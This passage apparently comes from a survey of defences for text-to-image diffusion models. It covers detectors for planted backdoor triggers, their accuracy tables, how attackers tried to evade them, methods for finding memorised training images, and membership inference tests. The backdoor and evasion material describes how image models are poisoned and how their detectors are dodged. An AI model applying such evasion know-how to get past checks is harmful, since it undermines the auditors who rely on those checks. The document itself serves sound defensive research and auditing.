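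To decide what counts as abrupt, the detector uses 500 clean prompts to compute the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the score at each step. It flags a prompt if the score at any monitored step exceeds

$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\,\sigma_t$$

The multiplier $k_t$ runs from 2.5 at the step where clean scores vary most to 6 at the step where they vary least. If the example's step has a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004, and standard deviations across the monitored steps range from 0.001 to 0.006, then $k_t$ is 3.9 and the threshold is 0.010 + 3.9 × 0.004, or about 0.026. The ordinary prompt's score is well below this threshold, and the triggered prompt's score is well above it.

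The threshold needs this margin because the detector checks about 30 of the 50 steps. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of ordinary prompts would set off at least one.

The researchers tested the detector on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two were versions of BadT2I, one triggered by a single token and the other by a sentence. For each backdoor, they used 500 ordinary and 500 triggered prompts. They compared the detector with NaviT2I, both versions of T2IShield, and UFID, which generates several images from variations of a prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously similar.

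| Accuracy | T2IShield (CDA) | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Personalised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |
| Average | 56.5% | 64.5% | 75.1% | 86.1% |

The average gain over NaviT2I, the best baseline, is 11 percentage points. The comparison does not include DAA or SET, and its set of attacks differs from the one used to test SET, so the results do not show which of the newer detectors is best.

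In the EvilEdit test, all the triggered prompts mentioned dogs and none of the ordinary ones did, so a detector could gain accuracy by reacting to dogs in general. Including matched prompts about dogs without the trigger would rule this out.

An accuracy of 86.1% would be too low for a service to block requests automatically, because triggers are rare. If the detector were wrong on 14% of triggered prompts and 14% of ordinary ones, and one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, it would flag about 1,600 ordinary prompts for every triggered one it caught.

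### What TNC-Defense needs from the model's owner

TNC-Defense needs the noise predictions that the model produces at each step (the second level of access described earlier), but not the model's weights. A company could therefore give an auditor records of these predictions without handing over the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues recognise that companies may still worry that someone could use the records to copy the model. They suggest analysing the records in a secure, isolated computing environment that releases only the result, but they have not built one. The auditor would also need some assurance that the company had supplied genuine records.

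The tested prompts have to be run with the same guidance weight as the clean baseline, because the weight changes the size of the predicted noise. Detection became much worse when the baseline used a weight of 7.5 and the tested prompts used another. Keeping a separate baseline for each weight solved the problem. Changing the number of steps or the sampler mattered less, and accuracy stayed between 91% and 97% in the researchers' tests.

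Performance was lower on larger models. Accuracy averaged 78.5% over four backdoors on Stable Diffusion XL. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the researchers could test only the two versions of BadT2I, and accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 51.2% for NaviT2I. For that model, they also had to measure differences between latents instead of differences between noise predictions.

Repairing the backdoored models gave further evidence that the detector finds the steps where a backdoor acts. The researchers retrained the models on a window of steps chosen from the detector's results, using variations of a single flagged prompt. Across four backdoors, this reduced the average attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%. The same amount of retraining spread over all steps reduced it only to 29.7%.

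### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to avoid it. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep adjacent noise predictions similar. This made detection worse, but it also degraded the images, both with and without the trigger. They also tried to confine the BadT2I attack to the last 40% of denoising, which the detector does not monitor, but the attack never succeeded.

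The second result makes sense for a patch or an object, since the model determines an image's main content early. It may not hold for a backdoor that changes only fine texture. Beerens and Higham's tampering, which had no trigger, showed that changes too subtle for people to notice can still mislead a classifier.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues modified EvilEdit to interfere less with the end marker that DAA uses. The AUROC of DAA-S fell from 0.860 to 0.828, and the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%. In both studies, avoiding the detector had a downside for the attacker. But the people who designed the detectors also designed the attacks on them, and an outside team with more time might find a way with a smaller downside.

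### Detectors tuned to known attacks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* that detectors built around one abnormal pattern generalise poorly as attacks become more varied. Attention-based detectors do not reliably catch some of the backdoors described in 2026.

Published scores are a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a new backdoor, because they vary widely even for attacks with the same name. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors in three studies. The two figures in the last column are for the one-token and sentence versions of BadT2I.

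| Detector and attack | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Li, Li and colleagues | Wang, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (CDA) on BadT2I | 0.503 | 0.998 | 0.514 and 0.578 |
| DAA-S on BadT2I | 0.613 | 0.973 | Not tested |
| UFID on BadT2I | 0.701 | 0.287 | 0.452 and 0.603 |
| T2IShield (CDA) on IBA | 0.815 | 0.055 | Not tested |

This is partly because BadT2I can have different targets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used it to generate a particular object, while Wang, Gu and colleagues used it to insert a patch. The studies also used different triggers, prompts and training runs.

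An AUROC of 0.055 means that T2IShield almost always ranked the triggered prompts as less suspicious than the ordinary ones. The internal signal separated the two kinds of prompt well, but in the wrong direction. A researcher who knows the trigger could reverse the score and get 0.945, but an auditor who doesn't know it would have no reason to.

Training a detector on a wider range of attacks helps only if they resemble the new attack it has to detect. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained DAA-S on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion alone, its average AUROC over all five attacks was about 0.90. When they trained it on any of the other three, it generalised less well than the simpler version of DAA.

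Li, Liu and colleagues therefore train their detector only on ordinary generation. It summarises the attention, the latent and the predicted noise at each step, predicts how the summary will change by the next step, and flags a prompt if the prediction is badly wrong over a short period. Combining three signals makes the detector less dependent on any one. If the detector's normal prediction error is at most $\eta$, a triggered prompt is guaranteed to stand out only when the backdoor disturbs a step by more than $2\eta$, so a weaker disturbance could pass as normal variation.

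Any detector that learns its baseline from the suspect model's behaviour on ordinary prompts will treat tampering that affects every prompt as normal. Memorised training images can also produce unusual attention, so a flagged prompt may not indicate a backdoor.

Output tests remain useful for some backdoors. In the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, UFID used only the finished images and classified 99.8% of prompts correctly for VillanDiffusion, compared with 96.9% for SET. A backdoor that always produces the same picture is easy to recognise from its output. On the other four attacks, UFID did little better than guessing. It is also slow, taking 47 seconds per prompt in the tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. *BlackMirror* (2026) also uses only the output, and looks for mismatches between the prompt and what the image shows.

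### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Researchers have made more progress on model-level detection when the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. Noise consists of continuous numbers, so an auditor can start with a random pattern and adjust it gradually until it behaves like a trigger. *Elijah* (2023) searches for such a pattern, generates images with it and measures how similar the images are. A clean model should still produce varied images, while a backdoored one should keep producing the attacker's target.

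Later methods refine the search and the final test. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) tries to exclude patterns that make even a clean model produce uniform results, such as a black image. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) checks both the generated images and the statistics of the recovered pattern, because a model may have several targets. It flags the model if either check is positive, which catches more backdoors but can also add false alarms. All these methods rely on the search, and *PureDiffusion* (2024) notes that detection performance depends mainly on the quality of the recovered trigger.

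These methods do not address the usual risk for an image service, whose users control the prompt but often not the starting noise. Words are discrete, so an auditor cannot adjust them gradually as they can noise. The 2024 survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* found that research on recovering triggers had covered only those in images or noise. It listed recovering triggers in prompts as an open problem, partly because an attacker can insert them at different places or replace existing text with them.

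The number of possible triggers is also enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and searching through phrases might never find a backdoor like IBA, which responds to sentence structure. In 2026, Li, Li and colleagues still named the number of possible triggers as a major obstacle to model-level methods. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a newer method, STEDF, which aims to distinguish malicious models from benign ones by patterns in their weights and in how generation changes over time. But nobody has yet shown that an auditor can reliably rule out unknown prompt triggers in a text-to-image model.

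The problem becomes much easier once someone has used the trigger and an input-level detector has flagged the prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues replace each word with several words that carry little meaning and measure how far the suspicion score falls. If replacing one word makes the score drop sharply, that word is probably part of the trigger. For a 12-word prompt with five replacements per word, this takes 60 further runs. The auditor can then generate images with and without the suspected trigger from the same starting noise, and check whether the trigger consistently produces the same unwanted change.

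## Detecting memorised training images

A memorised image resembles a backdoor in that one prompt produces nearly the same picture whatever the starting noise, but the model learns it from the training data without anyone planting it. The picture may be a private photograph or a copyrighted work. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Midjourney, an image service, blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from imitating a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. The model could still recreate the photograph from prompts without that word.

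Outsiders often don't have the training data needed to find the original of a copied image, and searching billions of images for every output is slow, so researchers also look for signs of copying inside the model.

### Exact copies and templates

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some training images almost exactly. They generated 500 images per prompt and looked for prompts that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, reports that this method extracted roughly 100 images from 350,000 prompts.

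Webster found copies with far less computation, after noticing that a memorised prompt gives a sharp picture in a single denoising step because the network has only one image to return. An ordinary prompt gives a blurred average at that point. Webster ran the network once on each caption of the 2 million most duplicated training images, ranked the captions by how much the network changed the noise, and checked the highest-ranked ones.

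The search turned up three kinds of copy:

- Matching verbatim. The model reproduces the image that accompanied the prompt in the training data.
- Retrieval verbatim. The model reproduces a different training image.
- Template verbatim. The model reproduces most of an image but varies a fixed part of it. For example, an online shop may show the same furnished room with many different carpets, and the model then copies the room but changes the colour of the carpet.

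| Model | Duplicates removed before training | Matching | Retrieval | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Realistic Vision, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The counts aren't a fair comparison of the models, because Webster tried fewer prompts on some of them and entered about 100 by hand for Midjourney. Realistic Vision still reproduced images from the original training data, which shows that copying can survive fine-tuning.

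Memorisation here means that the model can reproduce all or part of a training image. Detecting whether a model was trained on an image it cannot reproduce requires a different kind of test.

### Why a perfect fit would only copy

A diffusion model learns from a finite set of images, and the network with the lowest possible training error would be useless for making new ones. Suppose the network receives a noisy image $y$, made by adding noise of size $\sigma$ to one of the training images $x_i$. The estimate of the clean image with the lowest average error is

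$$f(y)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This is an average of the training images, in which the images closest to $y$ get the most weight. For example, a training set might contain two one-pixel images, with values 0.2 and 0.8, and the noisy value $y$ might be 0.6. When $\sigma$ is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.51, and the estimate is 0.51. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, the second image has over 99% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.80. As the noise falls, the estimate approaches the training image closest to $y$, so a model that fitted its data perfectly would generate only copies of its training images.

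Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, explain why real models usually don't store each training image separately. A network with far fewer hidden units than training images cannot do so. If it has many similar examples to learn from, it does better by learning what they have in common.

If the image with value 0.8 appears 100 times in the training set, it gets 100 times the weight in this calculation, and the estimate at $\sigma = 1$ rises from 0.51 to 0.79. The network also trains on that image 100 times as often, so storing it reduces the total error much more than storing an image that appears once. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small network has a stable solution that stores the duplicated images and generalises from the rest.

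Webster cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion images used for Stable Diffusion 1 are near duplicates. But the model reproduces only some heavily duplicated images, so duplication alone does not determine what it memorises. Matching copies more often came from images whose captions were also duplicated. Templates had few exact duplicates but many near duplicates that differed in one area, which probably explains why removing duplicates left so many templates in Stable Diffusion 2.

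### The gap between predictions with and without the prompt

Wen and colleagues found that the two noise predictions used for guidance, with and without the prompt, differ more when the prompt leads to a memorised image. Their score is the average size of the difference over $T$ steps:

$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert e_{\text{cond}}-e_{\text{uncond}}\rVert$$

A high score is suspicious. The test requires no training data and almost no extra computation, since the sampler already makes both predictions.

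They tested it on 500 of Webster's memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2,000 other prompts, which they assumed were not memorised. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 76.0% of the memorised prompts from the first step of a single image, in 0.2 seconds. Ten steps raised this to 94.4%, and averaging over four images raised it to 98.2%. The best method that used finished images compared 32 images from the same prompt to see how alike they were. It detected 53.0% and took 79 seconds.

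Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain the gap mathematically. At the first step the latent is pure noise, so the best estimate without a prompt is close to the average of all the training images, $\mu$. With a memorised prompt, the estimate can already be close to the stored image, $x^*$. Guidance then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{guided}}\approx\mu+\omega\,(x^*-\mu)$$

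If one value in the latent is 0.1 on average and 0.5 in the stored image, a guidance weight of 7.5 gives 3.1, about six times the stored value. This exaggerated estimate affects the next latent, which both predictions use as input. The prompt therefore influences even the prediction made without it, and both predictions can come to match the stored image.

A small gap can therefore occur either because both predictions have reached the stored image or because both are far from it. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the average gap for memorised prompts peaked early and then shrank, though it stayed above the gap for other prompts during most of generation. An auditor who measured only the last steps could miss part of the signal.

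The gap can also help identify the words that trigger the copy. Wen and colleagues calculate how strongly the gap would respond to a small change in each token's vector. In their examples, changing the two most influential tokens largely stopped the copying, while larger changes elsewhere in the prompt did not. Some of the influential tokens were symbols or trivial words that a person would be unlikely to suspect.

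### Attention that stays on the prompt

In ordinary generation, most of the attention goes to the marker that begins every prompt. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, found that memorised prompts keep drawing attention to particular words, or to the end marker and the padding after it, which summarise the whole prompt. They measure how widely the attention is spread by its entropy:

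$$E=-\sum_i \bar a_i\log\bar a_i$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average attention to token $i$. The entropy is 0.39 if the start marker gets 90% of the attention and two other tokens get 5% each, and 1.05 if the start marker gets 20% and the other two get 40% each.

Memorised prompts have higher entropy than ordinary prompts late in generation but lower entropy at the first step. At the start, the model needs information from many words in an ordinary prompt but only from the trigger words in a memorised one. A threshold set for the late steps would therefore fail at the first step, and vice versa.

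The kind of copy affects which tokens receive the attention. For matching copies, the model attends more to the end marker and padding, probably because these distinguish one complete caption from another. For retrieval and template copies, it attends more to words that a group of similar captions shares. Other researchers have traced copying to individual neurons and attention heads, mainly to remove it.

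Ren and colleagues reported that a version of their attention test that reads one U-Net layer at the first step caught 98.0% of memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 97.7% on version 2.0, at a false positive rate of 3%. Later comparisons were much less favourable. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) cites figures from an earlier study in which an attention test of this kind caught 11.6% on version 1.4 and none on version 2.0, at a false positive rate of 1%.

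The stricter false positive rate explains some of the difference, and the choice of ordinary prompts may explain more. Ren and colleagues had ChatGPT write all 500 of their ordinary prompts, while the later study drew them from several sources. Prompts written by ChatGPT may be similar in length and style, which would make them easier to separate from web captions even if none of the captions were memorised.

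The accuracy of output tests also varied between experiments. Ren and colleagues compared 16 finished images per prompt and caught 98.0% of the memorised prompts on version 1.4. The one-step attention test caught as many, but took 0.1 seconds instead of 28. On version 2.0, comparing finished images caught only 42.8%. Most of the copies Webster found in version 2 were templates, whose changing parts make the finished images look less alike.

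### Copies of part of an image

A generated image may copy a logo or a face and surround it with new material. Chen, Liu and colleagues call this local memorisation in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024). It is harder to detect than a copy of the whole image because the new areas dilute measures taken over the whole image, such as the prediction gap and SSCD, a common similarity score from a neural network trained to recognise copied pictures.

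Chen and colleagues found a signal of memorisation that also shows which part of the image is copied. At the last denoising step of an ordinary image, almost no position attends to the marker that ends the prompt. In a memorised image, the copied areas still do, so they appear bright on the attention map. They call this a "bright ending".

They use the map as a mask $m$ that gives more weight to the prediction gap in the bright areas:

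$$d_{\text{local}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert(e_{\text{cond}}-e_{\text{uncond}})\circ m\rVert}{\text{mean}(m)}$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying position by position. Suppose an image has four positions, with a gap of 3 at the copied position and 1 at the others. The ordinary score for that step is 3.5. If the attention to the end marker is 0.4 at the copied position and 0 elsewhere, the masked score is 1.2 divided by the mask's mean of 0.1, or 12. A uniform mask would leave the score at 3.5.

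Chen and colleagues generated 16 images from each of 300 memorised prompts and compared them by eye with the training images. They labelled each image separately, because a prompt that can produce a copy doesn't always do so. The table gives the share of copies caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Steps used for the gap | Partial copies, ordinary gap | Partial copies, masked gap | Full copies, ordinary gap | Full copies, masked gap |
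|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 56.0% | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |

The mask helps most when the gap covers all 50 steps, but the ordinary gap already works well over the first ten. The mask is available only at the end of generation, so a service can't use it to save denoising steps. It is more useful to an auditor deciding which part of a picture to compare with a suspected original. Chen and colleagues did not compare their masks with hand-drawn outlines of the copied areas, so how accurately the masks locate copying is less certain than the improvement in detection.

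### The direction of the gap and broken images

Two studies from 2026 look beyond the size of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Asthana and Belagiannis also use the gap's direction. They argue that late in generation, the latent moves towards a memorised image with or without the prompt, so the prompt pushes it in the direction it was already going. For example, if the prediction without the prompt is (1, 2) and the prompt adds (2, 4), the cosine similarity between them is 1. If the prompt adds (2, −1), the similarity is 0, and the prompt is steering the image in a new direction.

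The detector adds this similarity, measured at a low-noise timestep, to the size of the gap at the noisiest timestep. It gives the network the same pure noise twice, changing only the timestep, and doesn't denoise anything. At the low-noise timestep, the network therefore processes pure noise as if it were an almost finished image. The theory describes images that really are almost finished, so the evidence for the detector is mainly experimental.

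With one noise sample, the method detected 93.5% of memorised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 89.6% for the size of the gap alone. On version 2.0, the figures were 79.1% and 73.9%. With four samples, the figures on version 2.0 were closer, at 89.0% and 87.6%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, began by observing that Stable Diffusion 1's default sampler often produces damaged pictures for memorised prompts, with oversharpened edges or broken textures. They trace this to guidance, which multiplies an already large gap and makes the latent overshoot. The sampler combines predictions from several earlier steps, so the error carries over instead of being corrected. Another common sampler, DDIM, gives clean-looking pictures, but the latents still change by abnormal amounts.

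This detector works much like TNC-Defense, but it measures how far the latent moves at each step instead of how much the noise prediction changes. The score for an image is its largest deviation from the average for 50 ordinary prompts, measured in standard deviations. Because the two detectors are similar, a flag from either could mean a backdoor or a memorised image.

The detector is about as accurate as the prediction gap. With one image per prompt and the first three steps, it caught 92.2% of memorised prompts, compared with 91.6% for the gap. With eight images, it caught 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for the gap. Its practical advantages are that it needs only the latents and lets a service correct the latent immediately instead of starting again. Huang and colleagues report that such corrections eliminated memorised images and took about 0.01 seconds per image. But they counted an image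 as memorised only if its SSCD score was above 0.5, and Chen and colleagues had found partial copies that score lower.

### How a small network stores an image

All of these tests require someone to run the model with the right prompt. Zhang and colleagues developed one that needs only the picture. It comes from a mathematical analysis of a network with two layers:

$$h=[W_1^\top y]_+\qquad f(y)=W_2\,h$$

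The first layer takes the dot product of the noisy image $y$ with each column of $W_1$, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative results with zero to give the activation $h$. The second layer uses $h$ to build an estimate of the clean image. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate plus a penalty on large weights.

Suppose the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images differ enough that the dot product of any two is negative. Zhang and colleagues prove that weights that store the images are then a local minimum of the training error, so no small change to the weights would reduce it. In this solution, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same, and each column is either zero or a training image multiplied by a constant. Without the penalty on large weights, the constant for image $x_i$ is $r_i=1/\sqrt{\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\sigma^2}$.

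For example, let the training images be (2, −1) and (−1, 2), with $\sigma = 0.2$, so that $r$ is about 0.445 for both. The network receives (2.1, −0.8), a noisy version of the first image. The input's dot product with the first image is 5.0, so the first unit's activation is 0.445 × 5.0, or 2.2. Its dot product with the second is −3.7, which becomes zero, so the activation vector is (2.2, 0). The second layer multiplies its first column by 2.2 and returns (1.98, −0.99), almost exactly the stored image.

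An activation like this, with one large value and zeros elsewhere, is nearly one-hot. It occurs because a single unit stores the whole image. The network processes unfamiliar inputs in the same way. For example, if the input is (1.5, 0.5), the output is (0.99, −0.50), a fainter copy of the first training image.

When a network has far fewer units than training images, the images have to share units. Zhang and colleagues derive a solution for this case in which the images form clusters, such as similar kinds of face, and the units for each cluster represent the main ways its images vary. A new face activates many of these units moderately. When the data contain duplicates, the same network can have single units for the duplicated images and shared units for everything else.

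Experiments with small networks matched the theory. When a network was trained on five photographs of faces, the columns of its weight matrix looked like those photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the columns showed general patterns instead, and the network generated new faces.

The proof is less direct evidence about Stable Diffusion, which has many more layers. It shows that a solution that stores the training data exists, but not that training must find it, though several training algorithms did in the small experiments. The proof also assumes that images do not have positive dot products, but real photographs often do. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed that assumption, the network still stored its training data, but in a processed form that mixed the images.

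### Standard deviation as a detector

To turn the theory into a test, Zhang and colleagues measure how uneven an activation is by its standard deviation. The activation (0, 0, 8, 0) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The activation (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0. The test takes four steps:

1. Add a little noise to the generated image, at timestep 50 out of 1,000.
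2. Run the denoising network once with an empty prompt and record the activations of one layer.
3. Keep the largest value of each channel (each number in the activation vector) across all positions.
4. Flag the image if the standard deviation of these values is above a threshold.

The detection method was tested on three models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. The other two were a transformer trained on part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and a smaller model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. The table gives the share of memorised samples detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

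| Test | Needs the prompt | LAION | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of activations | No | 96.1% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Earlier prompt-free test | No | 91.5% | 52.8% | 1.3% |
| Prediction gap | Yes | 96.1% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

On LAION, the new test caught 96.1%, the same as the older prediction gap when it had the prompt. The new test's clear advantage is that it works without prompts, so an auditor can use it on an image whose prompt nobody recorded or on a model that doesn't take text. However, it needs a finished image, while the prediction gap can flag a request at the first step.

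The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results probably overstate how well the test would work in practice. To label the images, Zhang and colleagues compared each one with its nearest training image. They counted it as memorised if the similarity was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5. They left out the images in between, which are the hardest cases and could include many partial copies. The CIFAR-10 test also used only 100 images of each kind, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to one image.

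Standard deviation is an imperfect measure of spikiness because it also depends on the activation's size. The activation (0, 8, 0, 8) has a standard deviation of 4, compared with about 3.5 for (0, 0, 8, 0), although it is less concentrated. Zhang and colleagues found that several alternatives separated the two groups about equally well. One, the ratio of two measures of a vector's length, does not change when the whole activation is scaled up.

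The abnormally long vectors that Loos and Linhardt found in about a quarter of photographs could also cause false alarms, because keeping the largest value of each channel lets a few unusual positions determine the result. An auditor could check whether flagged images contain such positions before concluding that the model has memorised them.

Image editing gave some further evidence that memorised images have a different internal structure from new ones. Zhang and colleagues added the average activation for a style to the activations of both kinds of image. New images took on the style gradually as the strength of the edit increased, while memorised ones changed little at first and then changed abruptly. These are visual examples, not measurements, and the researchers found the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 harder to work with.

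### Most flags are wrong when copies are rare

The tests above used a much larger share of memorised samples than an auditor is likely to find in practice, and in several tests about half the samples were memorised. Suppose one image in 1,000 is memorised and an auditor checks 100,000 images with a detector that catches 96.1% of memorised images at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector will flag 96 of the 100 memorised images and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

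The share of correct flags would fall below 3% if one prompt in 3,500 led to a copy, which is about the yield of the 2023 extraction. For half of its flags to be correct when one image in 1,000 is memorised, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. A test with 500 ordinary images is too small to measure a rate that low, because a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 0.6%.

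Such a detector is still useful as a first filter. It reduces 100,000 images to about 1,100, which the auditor can then compare with the training data. If the prompts are known, the auditor can instead generate more images from them. Webster did this by ranking captions with a one-step score and then generating 500 images from each of the most suspicious captions. The extra images made the results much more precise.

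### The same 500 prompts

Researchers developed or tested most of these detectors on the 500 prompts that Webster published for Stable Diffusion 1. For version 2.0, there are only 219 such prompts. Using the same prompts makes studies easier to compare, but it also means that several apparently independent successes depend on the same examples.

Webster's method of finding the prompts may favour the detectors. It searched only heavily duplicated images and selected captions that made the network change the noise sharply in one step, which is closely related to what the prediction gap at the first step measures. The list would probably omit a memorised image that takes shape slowly or that appeared only once in the training data, so high scores are weak evidence that a detector would find such an image.

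The labels are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues could obtain 446 of the 500 prompts with their paired training images, and generated 20 pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 135 prompts produced any picture with an SSCD score above 0.7 against the paired image. The other 311 are not necessarily mislabelled, because some may produce copies of a different training image or of only part of one. Chen and colleagues made their own selection and kept 300 of the 500 prompts.

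Many of the prompts also resemble one another, because retrieval and template prompts come in groups that share a sentence pattern, such as a series of captions for one company's floors. A detector that works on one caption in a series will probably work on the rest, so 500 prompts amount to fewer than 500 separate cases. An auditor could get a more realistic estimate of the detector's performance by using each series either to set the threshold or to test it, but not both.

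*MemBench* (2024) provides a larger set of 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1. Asthana and Belagiannis used it to test ways of preventing copies but still used Webster's prompts to test detection. More prompts for the same model would not show whether the signals also work on newer ones. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image tokens attend to one another, so tests based on attention to the start or end marker would need new thresholds and perhaps a new design. An auditor would need confirmed copies from such a model before relying on any of these detectors for it. Someone would first have to find those copies by generating images and comparing them with the training data.

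## Testing whether a particular image was in the training data

A diffusion model can learn from an image without being able to reproduce it. For example, a photograph of a beach may slightly improve how the model draws wet sand without leaving a copy that anyone could find. Membership inference tries to distinguish the images a model trained on, called members, from those it did not, called non-members. The distinction matters in lawsuits such as the one Getty Images, a picture agency, brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It also matters to anyone who suspects that private pictures have leaked into a training set.

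### Training images are slightly easier to denoise

Training lowers a diffusion model's error on its training images, so the model should remove noise from them a little more accurately than from similar images it wasn't trained on. The basic test adds noise to an image, runs the denoising network once and measures the squared error of the predicted noise. A low error suggests that the image was in the training data. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version that uses timestep 100 out of 1,000 and averages the error over five random draws of noise. The test works less well with much less or much more noise, because the task becomes easy or hard for every image.

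The result for a single image depends partly on the noise the auditor draws. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, argue that in large models this randomness can outweigh the difference between members and non-members. Averaging over more draws reduces the randomness, but it doesn't correct for some images being harder to denoise than others. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, point out that a complex member can have a higher error than a simple non-member.

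Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with an average of 0.100 for non-members and 0.099 for members, and a standard deviation of 0.020 for both. The AUROC is then 0.514, and a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% identifies only 1.1% of the members.

Researchers have tried to reduce both kinds of variation. *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression* (2023) sets a separate threshold for each image, based on the error one would expect if the image were a non-member. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) combines several noise predictions to make the result less dependent on a single draw. A test called PIA replaces the random noise with the network's own prediction for the clean image, then checks whether the network predicts the same noise again. SimA adds no noise at all. It gives the network the clean image, tells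 it that the image is at timestep $t$, and measures the size of the noise it predicts:

$$\text{score}=\lVert e_\theta(x_0,t)\rVert$$

An ideal network's estimate stays close to the nearest training images, so it removes little noise from a training image, and that image's score is low.

### What gradients and activations add

These tests need only noise predictions. An auditor with the weights can also compute the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would change the error:

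$$\nabla_\theta L=2\,\big(e_\theta(x_t,t)-e\big)^\top\nabla_\theta e_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Two images with the same error can have different gradients. If both errors are 0.1, but changing a certain weight affects the first prediction four times as much as the second, the first image's gradient for that weight is four times as large. Pang and colleagues expect smaller gradients for training images, because the model has already adjusted to them.

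A gradient has one number per weight, or about 114 million in one of the models tested, so the method keeps only the gradient's squared length in each layer. The method then trains a classifier on these lengths, using labelled examples from shadow models, which imitate the model under test but have known training data.

On a small model trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier caught 99.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A classifier that used the errors instead of the gradients caught 13.8%. However, the model had processed each of its 8,000 training images 400 times. The gradient test was also less accurate when the shadow models fitted their data more or less closely than the model under test, and an auditor may not know how long a developer trained a model.

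The little evidence on whether hidden activations reveal membership comes from text models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that features from inside the model raised the AUROC by an average of 0.062 over an earlier test that used only prediction errors. But a classifier that used only attention features had an AUROC of 0.525 when it was trained using shadow models and tested on a new kind of text. There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from activations. *DIME* (2026) cites earlier work on ordinary classifiers showing that, in the limit, a single number contains all the available information about membership. It is unclear whether this holds for diffusion models.

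### Some parts of the latent reveal more than others

Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, found that the numbers in the latent that most affect the decoded picture are also the most informative about membership. The researchers call this uneven memorisation, although they measured how easy members are to detect, not whether the model can reproduce them. Most tests instead give equal weight to every number in the latent when adding up the evidence.

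They define the influence of the latent's $i$-th number, $z_i$, as the squared rate at which the decoded picture $x$ changes with it:

$$\text{influence}_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_i}\right\rVert^2$$

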